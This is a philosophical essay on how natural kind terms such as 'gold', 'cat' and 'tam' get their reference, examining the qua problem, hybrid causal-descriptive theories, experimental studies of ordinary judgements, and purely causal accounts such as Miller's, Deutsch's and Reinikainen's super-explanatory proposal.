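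A hybrid theorist can reply that a child who learns "dog" from her parents borrows its reference, and that borrowers do not need the category. But a child who learns the word while looking at dogs may also be grounding it again, in which case she would still need the category. A better reply is that a namer can think of the category without having a word for it. A child may group dogs with birds, and separate both from cars, long before she can say "animal". The order in which children learn words would then show little about the order in which they acquire the corresponding thoughts.

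This reply ends the regress among words, but it doesn't explain what makes the thought about animals rather than living things. Jutronić considers this difficulty serious because defenders of the causal theory hoped to explain in naturalistic terms how words and thoughts come to be about anything, and the hybrid version begins with a thought that is already about something. Jutronić's preferred remedy follows a suggestion by Devitt and Sterelny and later work by Karen Neander. It starts from mental states simpler than concepts, explains what they represent partly by their biological function, and builds concepts from them.

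The hybrid theorist could instead concede that a few basic category words got their reference from causation alone. That would stop the regress, but the qua problem also arises for "animal". If causation alone can connect that word with animals and not with living things in general, it is no longer obvious why "echidna" needs a description. Miller concludes that the compromise with descriptivism was unwise and that no hybrid theory can solve the qua problem. Devitt came to doubt that he should have struggled with the problem at all, and wondered whether it belonged more to psychology than to philosophy.

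### Do ordinary judgements combine causes and descriptions?

Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept Possession, Experimental Semantics, and Hybrid Theories of Reference*, tested whether ordinary people use both causal and descriptive information when they judge what a word refers to. Their two experiments covered natural kinds and nominal kinds, which depend on a definition, as bachelors do. Participants read short stories that introduced unfamiliar words, such as "tyleritis", and judged what the words referred to. Causal and descriptive factors both affected the judgements, with no reliable difference between the two sorts of kind.

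Genone and Lombrozo found that the same individuals relied on both a word's causal origin and the description. This counts against the possibility that the group's results were mixed only because some participants judged by causal origin alone and others by the description alone.

Kind terms could be ambiguous rather than hybrid in meaning. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a natural kind term takes a causal reading in some conversations and a descriptive reading in others. Martí (2015), in *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, also prefers ambiguity and doubts that the hybrid theory is coherent. But we would expect speakers who were used to two meanings to notice them. In a 2009 experiment by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues, participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17 per cent did so, according to Devitt and Porter.

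Puljić and Doumas (2018), in *Experimentally Testing the Intuitions about Semantic Reference*, relay two criticisms of Genone and Lombrozo's method. The first is that participants may have reported what a speaker in the story meant, not what the word refers to. The second is that participants gave opinions about reference, when how people themselves use words is better evidence.

Puljić and Doumas tried to avoid both problems by using pictures. In one version, participants saw a photograph of Dora and another of Jenia, and read that Dora was the best speller under 24. They then saw Jenia's photograph again, with the statement that this person was the best speller under 24, and had to say who it was. "Dora" counted as a descriptivist answer and "Jenia" as a causal one. Other trials used imaginary natural kinds or places. Of the 40 people in the analysis, few gave causal answers consistently,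 and the type of item made no significant difference. By a lenient standard of consistency, most were descriptivists. By a strict one, descriptivists and people who mixed their answers were equally common. However, the task may be a poor measure of reference, because the photograph and the statement conflict. A participant who answers "Dora" may have decided that the experimenter showed the wrong picture.

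Devitt and Porter wanted evidence from people's own use of a word, and hoped it would support the causal theory. In their story, medieval researchers described an animal called the "catoblepas", which was like a bull, with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal has ever existed, but according to the story the researchers had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them.

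Devitt and Porter recruited the first 80 participants online and had them write what history of science textbooks should say about catoblepas. The researchers discarded 27 unclear answers. Other participants judged one of two statements true or false, and another group could choose between two similar statements. The table shows how many people in each test accepted or implied that catoblepas had existed.

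| Task | Answers counted | Existed | Did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what textbooks should say | 53 | 30 | 23 |
| Judge "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described" | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| Judge "Catoblepas did not really exist" | 40 | 7 | 33 |
| Choose between the two views | 40 | 22 | 16 |

In the last test, the remaining two people chose both statements. When participants saw only one statement, most agreed with it, whichever it was. Devitt and Porter think this is too large an effect to be explained by people's tendency to agree with what an experimenter shows them, which usually accounts for about 10 per cent. They then showed both statements, one after the other, to 62 new participants. Half contradicted themselves, 30 by accepting both statements and one by rejecting both.

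Devitt and Porter concluded that their test was faulty. "Catoblepas" had no established meaning in the participants' language, so their answers showed what they thought the experimenters meant by it. Devitt and Porter still regard the results as indirect evidence, because they assume that people treat an unfamiliar kind term much as they treat familiar ones. They think some kind terms refer causally and some descriptively, while words of practical importance, such as "water" and "salmon", are probably hybrids.

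That is a different hybrid theory from the one in *Language and Reality*. The medieval researchers thought of the wildebeests as animals, and they were right. By Devitt and Sterelny's original standard, the grounding succeeded regardless of what the researchers believed about scales and poisonous breath. Participants who denied that catoblepas existed were therefore giving descriptions more weight than that standard allows. Nobody asked the other participants whether "catoblepas" named wildebeests in particular or antelopes in general. The samples belonged to both kinds, and thinking of them as animals does not settle which kind the word names.

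In 2023 Devitt and Porter published a follow-up using words that already had a meaning. In one of its stories, as Martí describes it in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, a chef serves a synthetic seed that looks and tastes like rice and is equally nutritious but has a completely different genetic structure. Most answers about whether this was rice fitted the causal theory, but a substantial minority fitted descriptivism. The results for "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", a plant with little practical importance to most people, supported the causal theory.

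Martí doubts that such quick answers reveal much. She says she would not order the dish for a friend who has severe allergies but can safely eat rice, because a seed with a different genetic structure might have effects nobody has yet observed. That is a good reason to regard the seeds as two kinds of thing, but, as Martí recognises, it does not show that "rice" names only one of them, since people already use "jade" for both nephrite and jadeite.

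## Can speakers describe the effects and leave the cause to be found?

The people who named gold knew nothing about atomic nuclei, but they could see that it was yellow and flattened under a hammer without breaking. Stanford and Kitcher, in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (2000), argued that this sort of knowledge can settle which kind a word names. On their theory, speakers describe some effects of a kind's underlying nature and assume that these effects have a common cause, which scientists can identify later. Stanford and Kitcher meant this partly as an answer to John Locke, who doubted that people could name things by inner constitutions they knew nothing about.

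The theory is a hybrid, like Devitt and Sterelny's, but it requires the namer to notice what the sample is like rather than to put it in a category.

### Samples, foils and a common constituent

Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* quotes the full definition. A natural kind term comes with a range of samples, a range of foils, and a list of properties that members of the community can use. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to whatever has the inner constitution that is a "common constituent in the total causes" of all those properties in all the samples, provided that no foil has that constitution.

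The total cause of an effect is everything that together brings it about. A match lights because someone strikes it, but also because it is dry and there is oxygen in the room. A nugget looks yellow partly because of its atoms and partly because its surface is clean and the light is white.

Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, explains why the word can't refer to whatever has the total cause. A total cause guarantees its effect, so if "gold" referred to whatever has the total cause of a nugget's colour, all gold would have to be yellow. But tiny gold particles suspended in water look red. The nugget's colour is caused partly by its atoms, which have 79 protons, and partly by its size. The particles have the same kind of atoms but not the same size. If only the shared part of the cause matters, a thing can belong to the kind without having any of the listed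 properties.

Leaving the foils aside, Brigandt restates the rule as an intersection. Let Cᵢⱼ be the total cause of sample *j* having property *i*. Then:

*x* belongs to the kind if and only if *x* has every feature of inner constitution that all the Cᵢⱼ have in common.

Adding properties to the list therefore has the opposite effect to adding them in a description theory. If "gold" meant "yellow metal", adding "heavy" could only make the word apply to fewer things. In Brigandt's version, each new property adds another set of total causes, which can only reduce what all the causes have in common, so the word applies to the same things as before or to more.

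### Gold and its only stable isotope

Suppose the samples are gold nuggets, the foils are pieces of copper and iron pyrites, and the listed properties are being yellow, malleable and ductile. Copper is malleable and ductile but reddish. Pyrites is yellowish but shatters under a hammer. Each foil therefore lacks at least one listed property, as the definition requires.

The next step is to compare the causes. A nugget is yellow because its electrons absorb blue light. It is malleable and ductile because its electrons hold the atoms together while letting layers of them slide past one another. In both cases the electrons' behaviour depends on the number of protons in each nucleus, so atomic number 79 is part of every total cause. Pure copper and pure pyrites contain no atoms with that number. So "gold" seems to refer to the element.

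However, Stanford and Kitcher also ask why "gold" names the element and not its only stable isotope. Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Natural gold is all gold-197, with 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Other isotopes, such as gold-198, are radioactive, and half of any quantity of gold-198 decays in under three days. Every nugget an early speaker could have pointed at was therefore a sample of both the element and the isotope, and no foil available at the time would have distinguished them.

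The listed properties can separate the element from the isotope. Changing the number of neutrons barely affects the electrons, so it barely affects colour or malleability. It affects weight, because neutrons account for about 60 per cent of the mass of a gold-197 atom. If "heavy" were the only property on the list, the neutrons would be part of the common constituent, and the word might name the isotope. Adding "yellow" excludes the neutrons from the common constituent, because their number is not part of what makes the nugget yellow.

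This answer depends on a distinction between causes and background conditions. If the nuggets had consisted of any other isotope, their atoms would have decayed long before anyone found them. In that sense, the 118 neutrons in each atom are part of the total cause of there being a yellow nugget. A defender can reply that the neutrons explain why the nugget still exists, not why it is yellow. That is plausible, but a total cause was supposed to include everything the effect required, so the theory needs a narrower notion than "total cause" suggests.

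A second complication is that all three listed properties also depend on the atoms being bound together as a metal. Gold vapour consists mostly of separate atoms and is neither yellow nor malleable. If the word "gold" refers to things that share everything common to the total causes, it refers to metallic gold and not to the vapour. But engineers who coat glass by evaporating gold would not say that it stops being gold when it evaporates.

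Foils can't correct this. A copper foil rules out metals in general as the kind named, but any foil that excluded metallic gold would exclude the samples too. A further property could help if it did not depend on the atoms forming a metal, such as the frequencies of the X-rays an element gives off. But nobody knew about these until the twentieth century, and the definition allows only properties that the community can use when it introduces the word. A defender could instead insist that being a vapour or a solid is not part of a thing's inner constitution. This is natural if the namer is naming a substance, but "substance" is just the sort of category that Devitt and Sterelny wanted him to have in mind.

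### The green stone again

The word "tam", which a speaker introduced by pointing at green nephrite, shows how much can depend on the list. Suppose the foils are a single crystal of black hornblende and a colourless crystal of quartz. Nephrite is green and tough, meaning hard to break, and neither foil is green or tough.

Nephrite is tough because of its dense mesh of tremolite and actinolite fibres. The total cause of its green colour includes both its iron and the crystal structure around the iron. Similarly, chromium makes rubies red and emeralds green because the surrounding crystals differ.

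If the speaker lists only "tough", the common constituent is the mesh of fibres, and "tam" names nephrite of any colour. If he lists only "green", the common constituent is tremolite or actinolite containing iron. The word then excludes white nephrite, which has almost no iron, but includes loose green crystals of actinolite, which have no mesh. If he lists both properties, the iron is excluded because it does not explain the toughness, and the mesh because it does not explain the colour. Only the composition and structure of tremolite and actinolite remain, so "tam" applies to both minerals in any form. Adding "tough" to "green" therefore broadens the word, even if the speaker meant to make it more precise.

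Now suppose the speaker includes a piece of green jadeite among his samples. Jadeite is also tough, because its crystals interlock tightly, and its green can come from chromium instead of iron. The table compares the results, where the common constituent is everything that the total causes share.

| Listed properties | Samples: green nephrite only | Samples: green nephrite and green jadeite |
|---|---|---|
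| Tough | Nephrite of any colour | Tightly interlocking chain silicates, including nephrite and jadeite |
| Green | Tremolite and actinolite containing iron | Nothing |
| Green and tough | Tremolite and actinolite in any form | Nothing |

In the two cases where "tam" refers to nothing, the causes still have something in common. Nephrite and jadeite are both chain silicates, and both contain metal atoms that colour them. But hornblende, a foil, is also a chain silicate and contains iron, so the common constituent fails the last part of the definition. Without that foil, "tam" would have had a very broad reference.

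Only one of the six combinations gives the speaker a word for nephrite. He could not have known which one without knowing why nephrite is green and why it is tough.

### When there is no common cause

Stanford and Kitcher accept that an attempt to name a kind can fail. As Schloeder explains, they think speakers assume, when they introduce a word, that the samples share a suitable inner constitution. If that assumption is false, the word refers to nothing, although people may go on using it for a while.

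This seems right for "witch". People accused of witchcraft had supposedly caused illnesses and failed harvests, but nothing in their inner constitution was a common cause of these misfortunes. The theory can therefore explain why the word refers to nobody, and it doesn't have to make a pact with the Devil part of the word's meaning.

The account is less convincing when one bad sample makes a word fail. The list keeps out some mistakes, since a piece of pyrites isn't malleable and so can't count as a sample of gold if "malleable" is on the list. But a piece of jadeite in a pile of green nephrite has both properties the speaker listed. On a strict reading, that single piece would leave "tam" without a reference, even if the other fifty stones were nephrite. Stanford and Kitcher could borrow Kripke's "almost all", but they would then face the same difficulty in telling mistakes from genuine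 samples.

### Must the list be true?

Listing properties has an advantage over naming a category when the namer is wrong about what he is looking at. If cats turned out to be robots or demons, they would still have whiskers and catch mice. As long as something in their constitution explained these properties, "cat" would refer to them. By the same reasoning, "Key sparrow" would name the birdwatcher's robots, contrary to Thomasson's judgement.

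But the listed properties must be true of the samples. In Kripke's example, the air around the gold mines makes a blue metal look yellow. No sample is yellow, so if "yellow" is on the list, "gold" has never referred to anything. His objection from error therefore returns, but in a weaker form, because the namer can instead list "looks yellow here", which is true of the blue metal at the mines. The air helps cause that appearance but is not part of the metal's inner constitution.

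Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, proposes a similar remedy for words that name unobservable entities. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercuric oxide with focused sunlight and collected a gas that supported breathing and burning much better than ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed it contained no phlogiston. Hao thinks Priestley still referred to oxygen, mainly because he had isolated it. On Hao's view, a description that includes the experimental conditions can be exactly true and remain true when chemists give up the theory behind it.

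Hao is responding to a problem that the philosopher Stathis Psillos raised for descriptions of causes. A description that is too rich fits nothing, and one that is too thin fits too easily. If "phlogiston" meant "whatever causes combustion", for example, it would refer to oxygen. In Stanford and Kitcher's theory, a list of properties can also be too rich even if the samples have every property on it, because the more properties it includes, the less their causes may have in common.

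Kripke's objection from ignorance is easier to answer. As in Devitt and Sterelny's theory, speakers who borrow the word don't need this knowledge, and the namers need to know only enough to tell their samples from their foils. But the namers also need words or thoughts for the listed properties, so the regress that arose for "animal" could arise again for "yellow".

### Who chooses the effects?

Anyone who handles a nugget notices that it is yellow, heavy, soft, shiny and cold to the touch. The definition does not specify which of these properties belong on the list, and a different choice can give the word a different reference. Stanford and Kitcher partly replace the question of which kind the namer meant with the question of which effects he had in mind. That is an improvement, since he can answer the second question without knowing any chemistry, but many namers probably have no definite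 list in mind.

Iikawa and Sasaki's *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* proposes instead that the descriptions of relevant future theorists help determine what a word refers to now. According to Hao, they require that early speakers and the future theory share some descriptions, and that the theory explain why those descriptions pick out the thing in question. Hao objects that their account does not tie the word to the observed phenomena that made the theory successful. Their account also makes what a speaker refers to today depend on a theory that nobody has yet worked out, which is hard to accept if the speaker has already named something.

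Brigandt argues instead that the purposes for which people use a word help to determine its reference. His example is "homology", the biologists' term for a correspondence between structures. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Biologists who compare species apply the term only between species. Those who study how bodies develop also apply it within a single animal, such as between two vertebrae, because they want to explain why the same structure appears more than once.

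A defender of samples and foils could say that comparative biologists use repeated structures, such as vertebrae, as foils. Brigandt replies that labelling such structures as foils did not matter to early comparative biologists, because their interest in comparing species already determined what the word covered. When a comparative biologist now denies that two vertebrae in one animal are homologous, she is applying a concept that already excludes them. Brigandt suggests in *Biological Kinds and the Causal Theory of Reference* that the concept of a species would provide a similar example.

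The objection is strong against the idea that foils must determine which kind a word names, because people often know what they would exclude before anybody shows them an example. It is weaker against the list of properties. A stone carver cares whether a stone is tough, which could explain why "tough" is on his list and "green" is not. Brigandt recognises that causal theorists can give purposes this indirect role, but thinks purposes also affect reference directly. The indirect role might be enough for "tam", as long as the carver's interest in toughness was definite when he introduced the word.

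## Can causation pick out the kind without any description?

A stone carver who introduces the word "tam" may never have considered whether he is naming stones for their toughness or their colour. A hybrid theorist still has to find a true description in the carver's mind that settles which kind the word names. Purely causal theorists deny that he needs a true description of the sample, at least when he is naming a kind that people can see and handle, such as elephants or gold. They can accept that a theoretical word like "electron" gets its reference partly from a description.

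On a purely causal view, a namer can successfully name a kind while being wrong about almost everything about it. In Papic's example, "kangaroo" would still refer to kangaroos if they turned out to be angels. The view would also end the regress about "animal". But something has to connect "kangaroo" with kangaroos and not with marsupials in general, and a causal theorist can't explain that connection by saying that the namer was thinking of them as kangaroos.

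### Learning to tell kangaroos apart

Jutronić describes a different solution that Sterelny proposed in a 1983 paper, before he and Devitt turned to category words. The namer must have in mind some of the sample's causal powers, meaning things it can do, for example by thinking of a cat as a mouse-catcher. The namer must also be able to tell members of the kind from other things reasonably reliably. This is a practical ability, like recognising shapes, and a person can have it without being able to explain how he does it. Sterelny thought that it depends partly on the person's surroundings as well as on what is in his head.

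Having a kind's causal powers in mind seems to mean having a description in mind, so a purely causal theorist has to rely on the speaker's ability to recognize members of the kind. Richard Miller objected in 1992 that this ability leaves too many kinds as candidates. Anyone who can reliably spot kangaroos can also spot hopping marsupials, speedy herbivores, tourist attractions and sources of food.

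The strength of this objection depends on what counts as reliable. A man who says "kangaroo" only when he sees one is never wrong that a marsupial is present. But he says nothing when he sees a koala, so he can't reliably discriminate marsupials if that requires not missing any. Counting missed cases as errors therefore rules out *marsupial* and *source of food*. It does not rule out *hopping marsupial* where kangaroos are the only marsupials that hop, because discriminating kangaroos there is the same ability as discriminating hopping marsupials.

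Miller's own solution adds a condition on how the namer got the ability:

A speaker can use contact with a sample to ground a word in kind Q if the sample, by being a member of Q, causes the speaker to become reliably able to tell Qs from other things.

Miller thinks that anyone who meets a kangaroo acquires a disposition to think "kangaroo" on meeting kangaroos, but not on meeting other marsupials or other food. The person need not be aware of the properties that produced the disposition. Miller points out that children who know fewer than a hundred words learn "dog" and "cat" easily, and that other mammals also react to underlying natures they know nothing about. In his view, any descriptions the children later come up with are by-products.

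The condition depends on the phrase "as a member of Q", which Miller explains by asking what would have happened if the sample had been different. The word could name marsupials only if a marsupial that was not a kangaroo would have taught the speaker to discriminate marsupials. That is presumably false, since someone who met a koala would have learned to recognise koalas. Applying the same test to kangaroos means supposing that the animal was a kangaroo but not a marsupial, which is impossible. On the usual logical treatment, any conditional with an impossible supposition is true, including the conditional that such an animal would have taught the speaker to recognise teapots. The test therefore provides no positive support for *kangaroo* as the kind named.

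Miller could drop that test and apply the other one repeatedly, to narrower and narrower kinds. Suppose the sample is a red kangaroo. If a grey kangaroo would also have taught the speaker to recognise kangaroos in general, the word can name kangaroos. If it would have taught him to recognise only grey ones, the word names red kangaroos. Which kind the word names then depends on how the speaker generalises from a single animal, and Miller treats this as a brute fact about people. Jutronić objects that a solution to the qua problem has to explain this fact, since the animal in front of the namer is both a kangaroo and a marsupial. Some causal theorists, such as Maddy, look for the explanation in the brain.

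Requiring namers to be able to recognise other members of the kind may also be too strict. A traveller who glimpses one strange bird and names its kind might not recognise another bird of that kind. Reinikainen, whose causal theory has no such requirement, mentions someone who has only seen very hairy cats and refuses to call a hairless one a cat. It is still a cat, because its likeness to the hairy cats does not depend on anyone's ability to notice it. Miller could reply that a reliable ability allows for occasional mistakes, but this doesn't help with the traveller, who may not have the ability at all.

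Jessica Brown's 1998 account also ties a kind term to an ability to recognise the kind. She wanted to solve both the qua problem and what she calls the composition problem, which arises because natural samples are often impure. Gold nuggets usually contain some silver, and river water contains dissolved minerals, so "the same stuff as this" might name a mixture. An ability to recognise the kind could help, because someone who responds in the same way to nuggets with different amounts of silver is not responding to any particular alloy.

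Brown argues that people who know no chemistry can have an ability to recognise gold itself, not merely a golden appearance, even if a duplicate exists or could exist elsewhere. This is plausible for people who can tell gold from pyrites with a hammer. But all natural gold is gold-197, so in their surroundings an ability to recognise the element is also an ability to recognise the isotope. An ability to recognise things therefore can't single out one of two kinds that always occur together where the namer lives.

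### The hot acid and the beaker

Deutsch (2021) argues in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* that the problem is an illusion. He borrows an example from Miller in which somebody pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks. It breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic, and nobody finds this mysterious. Deutsch thinks naming works the same way. In Mallon's example, the elephant that Adam names is also a mammal, and it is grey and loud. But its being an elephant causes him to introduce the word, so the word names elephants.

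The argument assumes that causes have their effects because of some of their properties and not others. Papic points out that not every theory of causation allows for this. Donald Davidson holds that causes are whole events, and nothing in his view singles out one property of an event as the cause. Jaegwon Kim's theory suits Deutsch better, because it treats an event as an object's having a property at a time.

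Papic grants Deutsch the assumption and asks how to tell which properties are causally relevant. He offers no test of his own, but the philosophers he cites discuss one that she thinks he would accept. A property of the cause is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it, and irrelevant if the effect would have happened anyway. A cold liquid would not have broken the beaker, but a hot liquid that was not acidic would have. In Adam's case, Deutsch needs two such statements to be true:

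1. If the thing in front of Adam had not been an elephant, he would not have spoken the words that introduced "elephant".
2. If it had not been loud, he would have spoken them anyway.

Papic argues that even if both are true, they do not make being an elephant the only relevant property. Heat was not the only relevant property in the beaker's case either, since a beaker with thicker glass or a different shape might have survived. This is no problem for the beaker, because an effect can depend on many things at once, but a word with a determinate reference has to name one kind.

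Deutsch might try to separate the cause from background conditions, such as the oxygen that a fire needs. Papic replies that what counts as background depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the event, so this distinction can't give reference an objective causal basis. Besides, some events have several causes even after we set the background aside.

Some of her examples are more damaging than others. Adam would not have named the elephant if he had not perceived it, but perceiving is something Adam did, not a property of the elephant. Its size and location are properties, and they pass the test, because Adam would never have named a microscopic elephant or one on the other side of the world. Papic thinks that considering only the sample's properties already assumes part of a solution, since something must make this animal the sample. That is true of the problem as a whole, but if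 we grant that Adam has singled out the animal and wants a word for a natural kind, neither its size nor its location is a candidate for what the word names.

The test can't exclude *mammal*, though. Anything that is not a mammal can't be an elephant, so if only an elephant would have prompted Adam's words, then only a mammal would have prompted them. *Vertebrate* and *animal* pass for the same reason, as does any other kind that includes all elephants. Deutsch's analogy doesn't address this part of the problem, because being hot and being acidic are independent of each other, while an elephant has to be a mammal.

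A causal theorist could require the cause to match the effect more closely. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color was enough to cause the peck, but any other shade of red would have worked, so it seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the thing was red. By the same reasoning, if Adam would have spoken in response to an elephant and to nothing else, the animal's being an elephant matches the effect better than its being a mammal.

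But how selective Adam is about speaking does not determine what his word names. Papic imagines that Adam has already decided to call the next animal he sees an "elephant", whatever it is. He would then have said the same words if he had seen a mouse, so the first statement is false. On the corresponding proposal, his word would name animals in general. Yet it seems more natural to say that the word names elephants if he sees an elephant, and would have named mice if he had seen a mouse.

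Miller's version handles this case better, because a mouse would have left Adam with a different ability even if it had prompted the same words. Deutsch's version drops the ability, and so loses the effect that varies with the kind of animal in front of the namer.

Papic also objects that Adam's intention to name something is one of the causes, since he would not have introduced a word if he had only meant to hunt the animal. Deutsch accepts that namers want to name things but denies that the content of an intention helps to fix the reference. Papic replies that causal relevance gives Deutsch no reason to exclude that content, and that he might as well adopt a hybrid theory. This last step seems too quick, because a hybrid theory requires a true description of the elephant. Adam can't name anything without intending to, but that intention doesn't describe the elephant.

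### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen's 2024 proposal relies on how the sample's properties are related to one another, not only on which of them caused the naming. He takes its central notion, the super-explanatory property, from *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* (Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau, 2020). A super-explanatory property of a kind explains most of the kind's other typical properties and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure, for example, explains its freezing and boiling points and why it dissolves so many things. Godman and colleagues argue that kinds typically have such properties and that these are their essential properties.

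For a biological kind, they choose ancestry. Cats share so many features because they inherited them from the same ancestors. Devitt (2021) argues instead, in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, that the essence of a species is at least partly intrinsic and mostly genetic. Reinikainen tries to avoid the dispute by combining a cat's genetic material, its ancestry, and the conditions in which it grew up.

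Suppose a speaker points at a cat and says, "I name that kind of thing 'cat'." Reinikainen treats the naming as an effect of the properties the speaker perceives, such as having whiskers, being a predator and being cute. Being a cat explains why the animal has these properties, but having whiskers does not explain why it is a cat. The word therefore names cats and not whiskered things. The speaker does not need to know any of this, and could even be wrong about whether cats are animals.

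This also answers the question, left open by Stanford and Kitcher, of how a particular effect gets onto the namer's list. Reinikainen's namer has no list, since the effects that matter are the ones that reached his senses.

The harder choice is between *cat* and wider kinds, such as *mammal*. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Reinikainen that being a mammal is also super-explanatory, for the properties typical of mammals. He replied that a super-explanatory property must explain the vast majority of the properties that the speaker readily perceives during the naming.

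He states the argument with nested sets. Let A be all the perceivable properties of this particular cat. Let C contain the ones that being a cat explains, F the ones that being a feline explains (lions and tigers are also felines) and M the ones that being a mammal explains. Then:

M ⊂ F ⊂ C ⊆ A

Each set is contained in the next, because being a cat explains everything about the animal that being a feline explains, and more. Only C includes the vast majority of A, so being a cat is the only property that is super-explanatory relative to A, and the word names cats.

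The argument depends heavily on what A contains. Reinikainen himself points out that a tiger cub would also have whiskers, be a predator and be cute. If the speaker perceived only these three properties, being a feline would explain them as well as being a cat would. The argument works only if the speaker also perceives something that distinguishes cats from other felines, such as their small adult size.

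### Would a breed explain more?

Suppose the cat is a Siamese. Its body is pale, but its face, ears, paws and tail are dark, because an enzyme needed for dark pigment works only in the cooler parts of its body. Being a Siamese explains this pattern and, by Reinikainen's reasoning about cats and felines, also explains everything that being a cat explains. The table uses invented numbers for a speaker who perceives 20 properties.

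| Kind | Properties it explains | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 8 | 40% |
| Feline | 13 | 65% |
| Cat | 18 | 90% |
| Siamese cat | 20 | 100% |

If the word names the kind that explains the most perceived properties, it names Siamese cats. There is also no reason to stop at the breed, since the animal's own genes and history would explain even its torn ear. Reinikainen requires a kind to explain only the vast majority of the properties, so *cat* also passes, with 90 per cent. Two kinds then pass, and the word still has no unique reference. In a footnote, Reinikainen leaves for further study whether a set of perceived properties could have more than one super-explanatory property, but he thinks many kinds, including cats, have only one. The Siamese is a counterexample unless he can explain why breeds do not count.

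He could add that the word names the broadest kind that explains the vast majority of the properties. With the numbers in the table, this gives the right result if "vast majority" means 80 per cent, but if it means 60 per cent, the word would wrongly name felines. The percentages also depend on whether the cat's whiskers count as one property or as two dozen. Quine's objection to measuring similarity by counting shared properties applies here too.

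Another reply is that being a Siamese does not really explain the whiskers, because cats of every breed have them. This is a reasonable restriction on explanation, but it also counts against *cat*. Almost all mammals have hair and are warm-blooded, so by the same standard being a mammal, not being a cat, explains why this animal has fur and is warm to the touch. Each kind then explains only what it adds to wider kinds, so the sets no longer nest, and *cat* may explain only a small part of what the speaker perceives. On the looser standard, the breed explains more than *cat*, and on the stricter one perhaps no kind explains the vast majority of what the speaker perceives. This seems a more serious difficulty than the reviewer's.

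More samples would help. If the speaker points at a Siamese, a Persian and a tabby, not all of them have dark faces, so the breed no longer explains more of what they share. On the looser standard, Reinikainen's theory then comes close to the simple rule that a word names the narrowest natural kind to which all the samples belong. This is progress, because samples alone could never exclude a broader kind. Under this rule, a speaker whose samples were all nephrite would not be naming amphiboles, even if he had no foil.

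However, the rule makes some words too narrow. A namer who travelled all over Australia would find only one species of echidna, which has a short beak. By the rule, "echidna" would name only that species, not the long-beaked echidnas of New Guinea. A defender could say that people later broadened the word by grounding it again in the long-beaked animals. But then a zoologist who saw a long-beaked echidna for the first time and said "That's an echidna too" would have been changing the word's meaning rather than reporting a discovery.

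Biologists also disagree about where a species ends. *Biological species* cites one count of 22 species concepts in use and a later count of 28. Domestic cats can breed with European wildcats, and taxonomists have classified them sometimes as one species and sometimes as two. Groups above the species now have a single accepted definition, which requires a group to include all the descendants of a common ancestor. Fish do not form such a group, because land vertebrates descend from the same ancestor. If ancestry is the super-explanatory property, someone who introduced "fish" by pointing at a trout, a shark and a lungfish may have named a group that includes land vertebrates, and therefore humans.

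### What the namer happens to perceive

Reinikainen measures a kind's explanatory power against what the speaker perceives, and people can perceive the same animal in very different ways. Suppose someone picks up a cat in complete darkness and introduces a word for "that kind of thing". She notices only that it is warm, furry and breathing. Being a mammal explains all of this, so the theory implies that she has named mammals, but that she would have named cats if a lamp had been on. It is more natural to think that the lamp would have helped her find out what she had named than that it would have changed what the word refers to.

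Reinikainen could count every property that the speaker might have perceived. His set A contains all the perceivable properties of the cat, although elsewhere he writes of properties that the speaker perceives, or perceives readily. If every perceivable property counts, it is hard to exclude what a vet could see through a microscope. If only readily perceived properties count, the reference depends partly on what people find easy to notice.

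That does not turn the theory into a hybrid. Someone can see a cat's whiskers without thinking of them as whiskers, so what she perceives can depend on her senses without depending on a true description. But Reinikainen also wanted reference not to depend on the namer's interests, and this is harder. He contrasts his view with that of Putnam, who imagined animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have silicon-based chemistry, and thought that whether they were tigers depended on the context. Reinikainen holds that they are not tigers, because a different property explains their stripes. Yet if reference depends on what the namer readily perceives, it may still depend on her interests. A stone carver notices how hard a stone is to break, while a jeweller handling the same stone may notice mainly its colour.

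Crane observes that philosophers of language tend to ask what natural kinds would have to be like for words to refer to them directly. Godman and colleagues introduced the original notion of a super-explanatory property to explain what is essential to a kind, so it does not invite the suspicion that it was shaped to suit a theory of reference. A version relative to a speaker's perceptions does, because the only reason to relativize the notion is to give the word the right reference.

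### How "animal" could refer and "witch" could not

The same adjustment allows Reinikainen to explain words for wider kinds. The reviewer had objected that, on his theory, causation alone could not ground a word above the level of species. In reply, he describes a speaker who perceives several kinds of animal and calls each an "animal". Being an animal then explains the properties she perceives. On this account, she can name cats first and animals later, without using either word to define the other.

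For this to work, the relevant properties must be the ones that her samples share. If she points at a rabbit, a trout and a beetle, being an animal explains why all three eat and move about, but not the fur, scales and six legs that she perceives. The account also assumes that she applies the same word to the rabbit and the beetle but not to a fern. She can do this without describing them to herself as animals, but she must already be treating them as alike, and Reinikainen does not explain why she does.

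He thinks that "witch" fails to refer mainly because no super-explanatory property made the people accused of witchcraft members of a distinct kind, rather than because people had false beliefs about them. To support this, he imagines that many of the accused had strange powers that came from Martian technology they had found, not from the Devil. We might then say that witches were real and that people had been wrong about where their powers came from. The case differs from that of the Key sparrows, where the robots had a common design and maker.

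Reinikainen concedes that the people accused of witchcraft had some things in common, since most of them were women, and that he doesn't know how much similarity a successful naming requires. But he does not mention that they were all human beings, the shared property that causes his theory the most trouble. Being human explains the vast majority of what anyone could perceive about them, including how they looked, walked and spoke. By the standard that makes "cat" refer to cats, "witch" should refer to human beings.

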